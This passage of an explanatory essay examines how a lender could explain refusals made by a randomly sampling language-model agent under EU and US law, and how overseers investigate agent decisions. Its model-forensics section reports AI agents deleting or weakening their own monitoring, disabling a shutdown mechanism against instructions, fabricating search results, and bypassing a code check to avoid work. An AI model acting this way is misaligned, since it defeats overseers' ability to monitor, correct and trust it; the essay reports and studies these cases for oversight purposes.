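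The judgment doesn't fully resolve the dispute over whether an explanation must cover the system or the individual decision. "Procedure and principles" sounds like a description of a system, while the press release's headline refers to an explanation of "how the decision was taken in respect of him or her". The distinction made little difference for CK, because a formula applied to her data would produce her score. The applicant's case is harder because the lender could accurately describe the procedure and principles that its agent applies to files like hers, and the description would be equally true of the 70 runs that approved her.

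CK's experience also supports Edwards and Veale's doubts. The dispute was over €10 a month, yet more than five years passed between the final ruling in her favor and the CJEU's judgment, and the case then had to go back to Vienna. Few people would persist for so long, but because she did, everyone in the EU can now rely on the Court's interpretation.

### What happens to trade secrets

The agency had relied on trade secrecy throughout. The Austrian data protection act generally ruled out access to personal data where access would reveal a business or trade secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule.

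A company that considers part of an explanation secret must now give that part to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to data about other people, such as the list of scores that the Austrian expert wanted. Under the GDPR, access should not harm trade secrets, but protecting them should not lead a company to refuse all information.

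This procedure helps with the accuracy problem. CK could not check whether the agency had given her data "equal weighting", but an authority with the formula and her data could recalculate the score. In the applicant's case, an authority could examine the lender's prompts and logs even if she never saw them. However, the lender rents its model from another company and may not have everything the authority wants.

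The disadvantage is that she must trust someone else's judgment. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* therefore calls the ruling only a first step for consumers, who still cannot directly obtain the weights that an agency considers secret.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and it places most of its duties on systems that it classifies as high-risk. Article 86, which the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* reproduces, gives people a right to an explanation when three conditions are met:

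1. A company or public body has made a decision about them on the basis of a high-risk system's output.
2. The system is one of those listed in Annex III of the Act, other than systems for critical infrastructure.
3. The decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Annex III covers uses of AI in areas such as hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. It includes systems intended to assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud. Coverage depends on a system's purpose, so the lender's agent would be included whether it was a language model or a scorecard.

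The person is entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The second is closer to an American statement of reasons than anything in the GDPR's articles, because it covers the decision itself. But the Act does not define "main elements", so it is unclear whether the applicant could demand to know why the agent refused her or only which parts of her file it considered.

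Article 86 applies even if a human made the final decision, as long as they based it on the system's output. If an employee seriously considered the agent's recommendation and then refused an applicant, she might have no right to an explanation under the GDPR but could have one under the AI Act. Article 86 also places the duty to explain on whoever used the system to make the decision. In CK's case, that would have been the phone operator, whereas under the GDPR the credit agency had to explain its score.

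However, the right applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program on algorithms and society, has published an article arguing that Article 86 will have limited practical effect because it overlaps with the GDPR and covers only high-risk systems. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* strengthens the first point, since Article 86 adds less when the GDPR provides more. Article 86 will probably matter most to people such as job applicants, whom software often ranks before a person chooses among them.

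### Whether Article 86 already applies

Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), took effect on July 27. It postponed the main rules on high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For the systems in Annex III, those rules now start on December 2, 2027. They include the requirements for logs and human oversight, which would help a lender explain its agent's decisions.

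The amendment did not change Article 86 or expressly postpone it. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions the amendment had not postponed still applied from August 2, 2026, and the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* contains no exception for Article 86. On a literal reading, the applicant could already use it.

But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes the systems in Annex III high-risk does not apply until December 2027. A lender could argue that no such system is legally high-risk until then. The applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists.

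The lender's position seems stronger because of another provision. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to companies that use high-risk systems introduced before the new date only if the systems' design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that put its agent into service in 2026 and left it alone might therefore owe no explanation under Article 86 even in 2028. (Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.)

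Few lenders would leave an agent unchanged for so long, because providers keep releasing new models and withdrawing old ones. Replacing the model could well count as a significant change in design, since Han found that a new release may decide some of the same cases differently.

### Newer rules on lending and proposed changes to the GDPR

For a small loan, the EU's new directive on consumer credit, Directive 2023/2225, may give the applicant a better option than Article 86. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* notes that the ruling is also relevant to this directive. Member states had to apply its rules from November 20, 2026.

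If a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess a consumer's creditworthiness, Article 18 of the directive lets the consumer ask for human intervention. She can then get a clear explanation of the assessment and of the logic and risks of the processing, give her view, and have the lender review its decision. A lender that turns her down must tell her that it used automated processing and that she has these rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 18 applies even when the decision is not fully automated, so the lender could not avoid these duties by having an employee approve the agent's recommendation.

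Human review may help the applicant more than an explanation. A loan officer who reviewed her file could approve the loan without establishing why the agent had refused it. If the lender just ran the agent again, she would have a 70 percent chance of approval, but only because of another random draw, and the rerun would not be human intervention.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of conditions under which companies may make fully automated decisions. The proposal would make clear that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would make it easier for a lender to justify using its agent, but would not remove the right to information about the agent's logic.

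The member states' governments seem less keen on the idea. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, found that a compromise text in the Council, where the governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. The proposed amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation when the changes to the AI Act took effect in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

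## The four accounts measured against the legal tests

Suppose that the lender had run all its tests before writing to the applicant, and had then drafted a letter from each of the four accounts:

- From the log: "We refused your application because of your short employment history."
- From the rate: "Our system refuses applications like yours in about 30 percent of runs."
- From resampling: "Our system became likely to refuse you when it called your income irregular, and more likely still when it mentioned your employment."
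- From the tests with changed inputs: "Your irregular deposits and your postcode both made a refusal more likely."

An American lender must state the principal reasons for its decision specifically and accurately, while a European lender must explain intelligibly how it used the applicant's data, so that she can contest the decision.

### How the drafts compare

The log draft is short and specific, and the lender could send it the same day. It may satisfy the CFPB's rule for judgmental systems, because the agent did review her employment. But the lender must also give the principal reasons. A longer employment history reduced refusals only from 30 in 100 to 24 in 100. Her deposits and postcode, which the draft leaves out, made a much larger difference.

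Whether the log draft is accurate also depends on how one interprets it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that a stated reason can mean that the decision depended on a factor, or that the factor was enough to support the decision. The lender has tested only the first claim. To test the second, it could put eight months of employment into an otherwise strong file and count the refusals. They also argue that a notice should compare the applicant with someone who only just qualifies. That comparison is awkward here because an agent that approves her file in 70 of 100 runs arguably treats her as such a person already.

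The rate draft is true and easy to understand, but it names nothing in her record, so it fails the American test. It also fails the European test, since it does not explain how the lender used her data. A European lender may still have to include it. The EU's Court of Justice held that the explanation must cover how the mechanism works and the result, with all relevant information about the procedure. If the agent can decide the same file either way, a description that leaves this out is incomplete. The judgment concerned a conventional score, so applying it to a stochastic agent is an extrapolation.

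Only the resampling draft and the log draft concern her own run. As written, the resampling draft is about the agent's sentences, and the Court rejected detailed descriptions of every step as too hard to follow. Shortened to "irregular income", it becomes specific and intelligible, but resampling can't show whether her postcode was also a principal reason.

The draft based on changed inputs names the two factors with the best evidence. But that evidence is about the agent. For her own refusal, it gives only lower bounds on the probabilities, 83 percent for the deposits and 60 percent for the postcode, before allowing for sampling error. Regulation B doesn't specify how to express such a probability. If larger tests confirmed the figures, naming both factors would be more accurate than leaving either out.

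Ranking several real influences is also difficult. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo developed to select reasons using Shapley values. In their example, a short credit history and heavy card use together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure assigns 2 of the 4 joint points to each factor, so a letter with two reasons names the late payments and the inquiries. Correcting the card figure alone would remove all 4 points, but if that figure was a mistake, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it. The lender's tests change one feature at a time, so they would detect such a pair but miss cases where either of two facts is enough for a refusal.

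Only the log draft was available when the agent acted. This matters little for a private lender, which has 30 days to send the notice and can use tests that describe the original decision. A federal agency would have more difficulty under *Chenery*, because it can't have relied on a test that hadn't yet been run.

| Draft | Specific | Accurate | Available at the time | Intelligible | Open to challenge |
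|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log: short employment history | Yes | Doubtful, as changing it barely alters the refusal rate | Yes | Yes | Yes, but winning would gain her little |
| Rate: 30 percent of runs | No | Yes, within sampling error | After extra runs | Yes | No, as it names nothing she could dispute |
| Resampling: irregular income | Yes, if shortened | Yes about the written reasoning, but it misses unwritten influences | After extra runs | Yes, if shortened | Yes, on how the agent read her income |
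| Changed inputs: deposits and postcode | Yes | Yes about the agent, and probably about her refusal | After extra runs | Yes | Yes, on the facts and on the use of her postcode |

### Whether acting on a reason would help

A true reason can be useless to the person who receives it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that applies for public housing but has too much money and already owns a suitable home. Either fact disqualifies it. A language model correctly explains that the family's assets are too high, but if the family reduces them and reapplies, it will be turned down because of the home.

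Arunkumar V tested the explanations that 20 models gave for decisions made under seven sets of fixed rules. In six of the seven, when a request was refused for two or more independent reasons, correcting just one left it refused at least 96 percent of the time. Checking whether the stated reason was correct did no better than chance at identifying the explanations that would help. Asking a strong model whether acting on the explanation would work did much better.

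Under fixed rules, an applicant who follows bad advice can tell it was bad when her second application fails, but a stochastic agent may approve her anyway. If she waits until she has five years in her job and applies again, the agent will approve her about 76 percent of the time. If approved, she would probably conclude that the letter was right, although she had a 70 percent chance with an unchanged file. Good advice can also stop working, because, as *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) notes, a model update may undo whatever an applicant has done to improve her chances.

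### "The draw went against you"

Since most runs would have approved her, the lender could write in a fifth draft, "The draw went against you." This correctly answers the investigator's question of why this run refused her when others did not, but it only partly answers her own question, because steady deposits would have made a refusal much less likely.

ECOA bans discrimination on certain grounds, and a random draw is not one of them. But the reasons in a notice for a judgmental decision must relate to factors in the applicant's record, which does not include the draw. Yet creditors must also disclose their actual reasons, however odd, and the CFPB's commentary does not mention chance. The most plausible reading is that a lender may mention the draw only in addition to those factors, because a letter that cited only chance would give the applicant nothing to correct or improve.

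Admitting to the draw would also undermine the refusal. If she applied three times with the same file, her chance of at least one approval would be 1 − 0.3³, or about 97 percent. A lender that disclosed this would end up lending to nearly everyone with such a file who kept applying, so it would have little reason to refuse them the first time.

### How often models reverse themselves

Recent measurements suggest that her case is unusual but plausible. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a medical agent ten times on each of 16 invented patients and compared the runs in pairs. The agent's action differed in 8.7 percent of pairs overall. The rate ranged from 2.2 percent for moving a patient to intensive care to 17.9 percent for urging caution with controlled drugs, a judgment for which the agent had no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from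 2.5 to 23.7 percent.

If an agent refuses a file with probability *p*, two runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 42 percent for the applicant. That is far above the medical average of 8.7 percent, but 75 of the 96 combinations of patient and action behind that average had the same result in all ten runs. In the other 21, pairs of runs disagreed about 40 percent of the time, so the applicant's file resembles those contested medical cases.

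Other tasks produce more reversals. *MetaPermit* (2026) gave a language model 50 requests for access permission, 20 times each, and only 32 percent of the requests got the same verdict every time. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) used a model to judge which of two systems had answered better. When the run was repeated without any changes, 21.2 percent of the individual outcomes changed, while the overall score stayed stable. The two systems were closely matched, which makes reversals more likely. Still, a lender that monitored only its total number of refusals could miss many reversals.

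### Whether an arbitrary refusal wrongs her

Research on arbitrary decisions by machines began with a different source of chance, the choice among equally accurate models. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019), Marx and colleagues studied predictions of whether people would reoffend. They use the term predictive multiplicity for cases where models that are equally accurate overall disagree about the same person, and they suggest that this may be another reason not to use machine learning for such predictions at all. Black and colleagues (2022) asked how an unfavorable decision can be justified to someone if an equally accurate model would have decided in their favor.

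Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 100 models on different samples of the same data about reoffending. All 100 agreed about one person and split evenly over another. They measure this by self-consistency, the chance that two of the models agree. If *B*₀ of *B* models give one answer and *B*₁ give the other, it is:

1 − 2*B*₀*B*₁/(*B*(*B* − 1))

For the applicant's 100 runs, this comes to about 0.58, where 1 is full agreement and 0.5 is what a coin toss would give. In one experiment with another type of model, nearly a quarter of the people had scores of about 0.5.

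In these studies, randomness affects only the training, and the trained model always gives the same person the same answer. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) compares this to a coin flip by the developer. The lender's agent, by contrast, makes a new random draw for each application.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman have given reasons to think the new coin is less harmful. They argue that a single lender's arbitrary refusal does not in itself wrong anyone. A lender that selects borrowers badly mainly fails to serve its own interests, and it has no general duty to applicants to serve them well. It can still wrong applicants in other ways, for example by discriminating or by ignoring criteria it had announced. Creel and Hellman are troubled when many lenders use the same system and so shut out the same person everywhere. If three lenders each ran this agent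 once on the applicant's file, all three would refuse her only 2.7 percent of the time, whereas a model with no randomness that refused her once would refuse her at all three.

Their argument is persuasive about isolated mistakes, but it doesn't fully apply to the lender's agent. They give little weight to the complaint that a lender should treat like cases alike, partly because they expect an algorithm to return the same result for the same input. This agent, however, could approve someone else with an identical file the same afternoon. The applicant's right to accurate reasons also doesn't depend on whether the arbitrariness wronged her.

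### What would make a lottery fair

Some philosophers go further and hold that fairness can require chance. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, start from John Broome's theory of claims. If two patients have equally strong claims to one kidney, giving it to either outright overrides the other's claim, whereas a lottery gives both a chance. When one claim is slightly stronger, Broome favors a lottery with unequal odds. Brad Hooker objects that a patient with a very weak claim could then win against one with a very strong claim.

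Jain and colleagues answer with a partial lottery, in which the strongest claims succeed outright and only those near the cutoff enter the draw. They tested this on Swiss unemployment data, with places on support programs for a quarter of the people. They gave half the places to the people a model ranked most at risk of long-term unemployment and drew lots for the rest among people near the cutoff. The lottery reduced the benefit of the programs by 0.8 percent on their measure.

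This argument supports some lotteries but is a poor defense of the agent's draw. It assumes scarcity, but a lender with enough money can approve every qualified applicant. Jain and colleagues reject lotteries in criminal justice because courts should judge each defendant separately, and such a lender's decisions seem similar. They also want a lottery's odds to depend on the strength of each person's claim. The applicant's postcode raised her risk of refusal, but it is hard to see how a postcode weakens a claim to a loan. Jain and colleagues reject human inconsistency as a substitute for a lottery on similar grounds, because social biases can concentrate the bad outcomes on disadvantaged groups.

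The lender could not fix this by telling the agent to refuse borderline files half the time. *Failure to Mix* (2025) found that language models do not reliably follow requested probabilities. When choosing between "0" and "1", all but one of the models tested clearly favored "1". The lender could instead use an ordinary random number generator outside the agent, publish the odds and prove that it had followed them. "The draw went against you" would then be a respectable part of an explanation, but the lender would still have to tell the applicant what in her file had made her case subject to a draw.

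### Deciding by majority

The lender could instead run the agent several times and follow the majority. If each run has a 30 percent chance of refusal, the majority of five runs would refuse the applicant 16 percent of the time, and the majority of 25 runs less than 2 percent. But if each run has a 50 percent chance of refusal, the majority's chance of refusal stays at 50 percent however many runs the lender adds. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' tests, voting over five runs removed 39 percent of the disagreement, with an interval of 18 to 64 percent.

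They warn that voting changes the policy as well as steadying it, because it magnifies differences between probabilities near one half and shrinks differences elsewhere. With 25 votes, the applicant's postcode would hardly matter, since she would nearly always get the loan with either one. But if someone's refusal rate were 60 percent with one postcode and 42 percent with another, voting would change those rates to 85 and 21 percent, widening the gap from 18 points to 64.

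The same effect makes individual decisions easier to explain. Suppose that steady deposits would lower another applicant's refusal rate in a single run from 70 percent to 30. With a majority vote of 25 runs, the rates become about 98 and 2 percent, so the lender could tell him with confidence that his deposits had made the difference. The lender could not learn this from the 25 logs, because they might contain several different reasons, and counting them would not show which one mattered. It would have to repeat the whole vote many times on changed versions of his file, and 100 repetitions would take 2,500 runs per version.

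### Removing the draw

Setting the temperature to zero takes less computation than voting. It eliminated the disagreement in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, but a model they accessed through an outside provider still gave conflicting answers. *LLM Output Drift* similarly reports that, at temperature zero, two small models always repeated their output exactly, while a larger one did so only 12.5 percent of the time.

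A model that always gives the same output for the same input can still be arbitrary. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had models rewrite consumers' complaints about financial companies in 36 styles, with instructions to keep every fact. Three AI systems, one of them at temperature zero, then decided what the company should do. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6 to 6.3 percent of the time. Some rewrites had changed a relevant fact by accident, but the differences persisted among the rewrites that passed an independent check.

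Priest then put every complaint into one standard style before the decision. For GPT-4o-mini, this removed 94 percent of the gap between writers who sounded more educated and those who sounded less educated, but individual decisions became no more stable. A lender that removed the draw might likewise find that changing a phrase in the application still reversed the outcome. The explanation "the draw went against you" would then be false, and the true one would be no easier to defend.

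*MetaPermit* uses the language model only to fill in attributes, from which a fixed rule makes the final decision. With this design, the share of requests that get the same verdict in all 20 runs rises from 32 to 42 percent. The gain is modest, but a lender with such a system would know exactly which recorded attributes led to a refusal and could list them in the notice. The applicant could still ask why the model had recorded her income as "irregular".

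### Sending split files to a person

Cooper and colleagues have their combined model abstain when its members disagree too much, and a lender could send files with inconsistent results to a loan officer. To find those files, the lender would have to run the model several times on each one. With five runs, about 17 percent of files like the applicant's would get the same result every time and never reach the officer. Priest cites earlier research in which abstaining on uncertain cases widened the gaps between groups, but detected no such effect from referring uncertain complaints.

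A referral adds to what an American lender has to explain. Under the CFPB's rule for gray bands, the reasons must come from both the score and the judgmental review, whichever comes first. If an agent counts as either stage, the lender would have to give the officer's reasons and also identify what in the agent's assessment counted against the applicant.

The officer's decision may also depend on the agent's random draw. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a way to test for this in college admissions. Reviewers see a score from one of two equally accurate models, chosen at random, so any effect on their decisions must come from that choice. A lender could show some officers a log that ends in refusal and others a log of the same file that ends in approval. If their decisions followed the logs, the outcome would still depend on the draw, and the lender would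 do better to hide the agent's decision until the officer had made one.

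## What an overseer can do with each kind of explanation

An accurate letter would help the applicant dispute her refusal, but it would not stop the agent from treating the next applicant the same way. Preventing that takes oversight, the ability of people outside the agent to correct its decisions. An overseer, such as a loan officer, an auditor or a regulator, has to notice that a decision was wrong, find the cause, choose a remedy that fits it, and check that the remedy worked.

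A rate can help an overseer notice a problem and check a repair. If refusals jump from 8 to 12 percent of all applications after a model update, something has probably changed. After a repair, the lender can see whether the rate has fallen. But an overseer cannot tell the cause from the rate, which can stay steady while individual decisions change.

Every decision already has a log, so the log is the natural place to look for errors such as a misapplied rule. An overseer can also use it to identify possible causes, but not to confirm them. Resampling is little help in noticing errors, because someone first has to pick a suspicious run, but it can show which part of that run to examine.

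An overseer can use tests with changed inputs for more tasks. The lender could swap postcodes in a random selection of files every month and discover a postcode effect before anyone complained. The same test would help confirm the cause of a disputed refusal and later show whether a repair had worked. However, somebody has to think of testing the postcode.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

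The experiment closest to the applicant's situation is a trial by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, describe. They asked 8,860 adults to judge five invented credit decisions, three of them wrong, and paid them for correct answers. Everyone saw the applicant's profile and an explanation. One group's explanation listed all the data available to the algorithm. The other groups learned which factors the algorithm had used and how important each was, in some cases with the sources of the data or the exact rule. The table gives the approximate share of people who judged each kind of decision correctly:

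| | All available data | Factors used | Factors and data sources | Factors, sources and exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Wrong data about the applicant | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Too much weight on one factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| A relevant factor ignored | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Confident of challenging a wrong decision | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

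People who learned more about the algorithm's logic were more confident but worse at noticing when the logic was bad. Belton and colleagues suggest that these participants may have checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule instead of whether the rule was sound. The trial had no group without an explanation, so it does not show that the applicant would be better off with no reasons. It does suggest that "short employment history" would help her more in noticing a wrong start date than in noticing that the agent had ignored her savings.

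Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested explanations written by language models. Five groups of 25 high-school graduates judged a model's answers to eight hard science and mathematics questions, half of which it got wrong. Those who saw only the answer accepted 54.2 percent of the wrong answers. The figure was 54.0 percent for those who also saw the model's full reasoning, 58.0 percent for those who saw an argument that the answer was right, and 46.9 percent for those who saw arguments on both sides.

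Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is correct. Their figures don't support this for the full reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4 to 75.0 percent and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The two-sided arguments look promising, but their 7-point lead could easily be due to chance, since each group had only about 100 judgments of wrong answers.

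The participants also rated how well each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They scored the one-sided argument highest and the full reasoning lowest, even though a different model had written the argument after the AI had answered. A loan officer might likewise find an invented rationale more helpful for understanding a decision than the agent's log.

An experiment by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, provides stronger evidence that explanations can hide errors. They had 162 people check answers that an AI had supposedly taken from articles about endangered animals. About 30 percent of the answers were wrong. People who could read the whole article accepted 71.5 percent of the answers, those who saw the three most relevant paragraphs accepted 64.7 percent, and those who saw only an AI's explanation of the answer accepted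 86.5 percent.

These averages and the groups' accuracy imply that people accepted roughly 60 percent of the wrong answers when they had the AI's explanation, compared with about 26 percent when they had the article and 19 percent when they had the paragraphs. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, because people with the explanation also accepted nearly all the right answers. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, which probably made the effect worse, but a lender's agent also writes its reasoning to support the decision it is about to make.

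An agent's log is longer than these explanations and harder to check. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 people. In one task, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, though the cart contained only two. In the last study, a redesigned display helped people find errors faster but barely changed their accuracy, though 12 people are too few to rule out a modest improvement. Those who missed an error were more confident than before. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

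A log that leaves something out may be the hardest kind to check. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that omissions were the flaws people were least likely to detect in a model's reasoning, and that people who missed a flaw trusted the model almost as much as when its reasoning was sound. The applicant's log never mentions her postcode, so even an officer who read it carefully would probably miss the postcode's influence.

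The paragraphs in Irons and colleagues' experiment suggest that reviewers do better with evidence than with an argument. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) takes this approach to long agent runs, testing whether automated monitors can find important choices the agent did not report and point to evidence the user can verify. The lender could similarly put the applicant's bank records next to the agent's claim that her income was irregular.

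The lender should also measure how well its officers review. In a preliminary study for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 12 people could describe times when they had checked an AI's work less carefully, but they did not always recognize this at the time. Asking officers whether they are paying attention is therefore unlikely to reveal much. Instead, the lender could slip some refusals it knows are wrong into their work and count how many they catch.

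### Why the remedy depends on the motive

When an overseer finds a wrong decision, the right remedy depends on the cause. If the agent treats seasonal wages as irregular income, a clearer instruction may be enough. If it treats certain postcodes as a sign of risk, the lender could remove postcodes from the files, although the agent might still infer the area from an employer's name. Neither change would help an applicant who was refused mostly because of an unlucky draw. In that case, the lender would need something like a majority vote or a referral.

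An agent that violates its instructions presents a harder choice. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of an agent that deletes the code its developer uses to monitor it. If the agent thought the code was slowing the program down, a simple filter that holds destructive commands for human approval should solve the problem. But if the agent meant to escape monitoring, it would look for a way around the filter, and the developer would need stronger and more expensive measures. The action is the same in both cases, so the developer has to establish the motive. The post calls this kind of investigation model forensics. An action counts as a mistake if the agent didn't realize it was causing harm, and as misalignment if the agent knowingly went against the user's intent.

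The post lists ten alarming cases that turned out to have more innocent explanations. In one, models solving math problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when told not to. They stopped once researchers made clear that the instruction to allow shutdown took priority over the math. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results after testers planted defamatory material about Anthropic, apparently because it thought the material was meant to manipulate it.

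The post's cases were selected to make this point, so they show that an innocent explanation is worth looking for, but not how often one is correct. The post gives two reasons not to skip the question and treat every such action as deliberate, as a cautious developer might: companies will resist expensive measures without good evidence, and skepticism about malicious AI is reasonable given how many past alarms had other causes.

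An overseer may not be able to establish a motive from the log alone. In October 2026, OpenAI still had no "satisfying explanation" even though it had logs of two agents that had weakened its monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### Combining evidence when nobody knows the true motive

The post recommends combining logs, resampling and tests with changed inputs. The log is essential at the start because investigators can use it to decide which motives to test. Even a perfect tool for answering yes-or-no questions about an agent would be of limited use to an investigator who didn't know what to ask.

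The findings should also be independent, meaning that no single flaw could have produced them all. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an agent acted deliberately, and makes three findings, each three times as likely if it did. If the findings are independent, the odds rise from 1:9 to 27:9, a probability of 75 percent. If all three come from the same misleading log, they may be worth no more than one finding, which would raise the probability to only 25 percent. In the applicant's case, the log, a summary of it and the agent's later answer to "why did you refuse her?" could all contain the same false reason, so their agreement would count for little. A test with a changed postcode would not depend on that reason.

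The main objection to these investigations is that nobody knows how often they reach the right answer, because nobody can look up an agent's true motive. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, bypassed a code check in 13 percent of runs, apparently to avoid work. To test whether it would also hide the bypass, the researchers let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. They expected a deceptive model to choose a narrow review more often after bypassing the check, but Kimi did not do so. This is some evidence against deception, but Kimi might have recognized the test or failed to see that a narrow review would protect it. *Model Incrimination* therefore reports only limited confidence that Kimi did not know it was going against the user's wishes.

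Researchers can partly get around the objection by building cases where they know why the model acted. The post describes an experiment in which the records of two copies of a model each show a $500 payment to an address that differs by one letter from a friend's. One copy had secret instructions to send the money there. The other did an ordinary task, and the researchers then changed the address throughout its records, so it appears to have used the only address it had. A good investigation should incriminate only the copy with secret instructions. Success with planted motives would be encouraging, but motives that develop in ordinary training may be harder to detect.

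An agent may also have no single motive. The post mentions that one part of a model might drive an action while another part represents disapproval of it. The post therefore uses "motivation" for any simple factor that helps to explain a model's behavior in many situations. This modest standard suits an overseer, whose remedy also has to work in untested situations.

Trying a remedy gives further evidence about the cause, but that evidence can mislead. If a clearer instruction ends the bad behavior, the agent was probably confused, but a deceptive agent might also behave better once it noticed that someone was watching. The lender faces a simpler version of this problem if it tells its agent to ignore postcodes and then searches the new logs for any mention of them. It will find none, but this doesn't show that the repair worked, because the old logs didn't mention postcodes either.

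The lender has to repeat the postcode swap instead. If the agent now refuses about 12 percent of the time with either postcode, 100 runs of each version leave a margin of error of about 9 percentage points on the difference. Reducing the margin to 3 points takes about 900 runs of each. The lender should also test files from other applicants, since an instruction that works on one file may not work on others.

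### Laws that rely on a human overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system. For the lender's agent, these duties start in December 2027.

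In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies of this kind and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. The policies may then do harm by making a faulty system look safe and shifting the blame for its errors to the employee who was supposed to catch them. Green would replace them with "institutional oversight". An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works, and a democratic process would then decide whether to approve the proposal.

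Research for the European Commission supports his doubts about individual reviewers. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. In interviews and workshops, professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness, according to EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025). Training them to spot bias would therefore solve only part of the problem.

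Article 14 already requires that overseers be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This requirement is a weak reply to Green, because somebody can be aware of the tendency and still miss a wrong refusal.

A human overseer does more than catch errors. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, describes oversight at its most basic as the ability to intervene or overrule an algorithm. If a computer finds an error in a loan decision, the applicant still needs someone with the authority to approve her loan. This is a reason to keep a person involved, but it doesn't show that the person is a safeguard against errors. Walter also warns that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea.

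The overseer's tools also matter. In most of these experiments, people had to judge an AI's output by reading about it and could not run the AI again. An auditor who can rerun the agent with a different postcode does not have to sense that something is wrong with a plausible log. This fits Green's proposal well, since a lender could show before using its agent that its tests would detect a postcode effect of a given size. EU Policy Lab likewise recommends combining technical measures, clear rules and continuous monitoring instead of relying on individual judgment.

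### What a lender must keep for a later inquiry

This testing is possible only if the lender has kept what it needs to run the agent again. *Article 12* of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, monitor the system in use, and notice substantial changes to it. But the Act lists minimum contents for these records only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in public places. *Record-keeping*, an online guide to the requirement, points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

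A lender could therefore record only the time, the application number and the word "refused" and argue that it had complied. That argument might fail, since such a record would hardly help anyone investigate a fault, but the Act leaves room for it. An inquiry that wanted to use all four accounts would need much more:

| What to keep | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| The full input, including the lender's standing instructions and the list of tools | To run the agent again with one thing changed |
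| Every tool result, and a copy of the other data that the tools could have reached | To resample even when the agent looks up something new |
| The complete logged reasoning | To find possible causes and choose where to resample |
| The sampling settings, such as the temperature | To give each token the same probability as in the original run |
| The exact model version, and continued access to it | To test the agent that made the decision and not its successor |
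| Access for someone independent of the developer | To run tests that the developer might not choose or report |

A missing item can make the results misleading as well as incomplete. If nobody had recorded the temperature, an investigator might run the applicant's file at zero, see few or no refusals, and conclude that nothing in her file made the agent likely to refuse it.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* treats a transcript and a snapshot of the agent's files as the minimum. These may not be enough if the agent used live services, because the services' responses will have changed. The post suggests having a language model imitate the services. This would let an inquiry continue, but an invented bank record could affect the agent differently from the real one.

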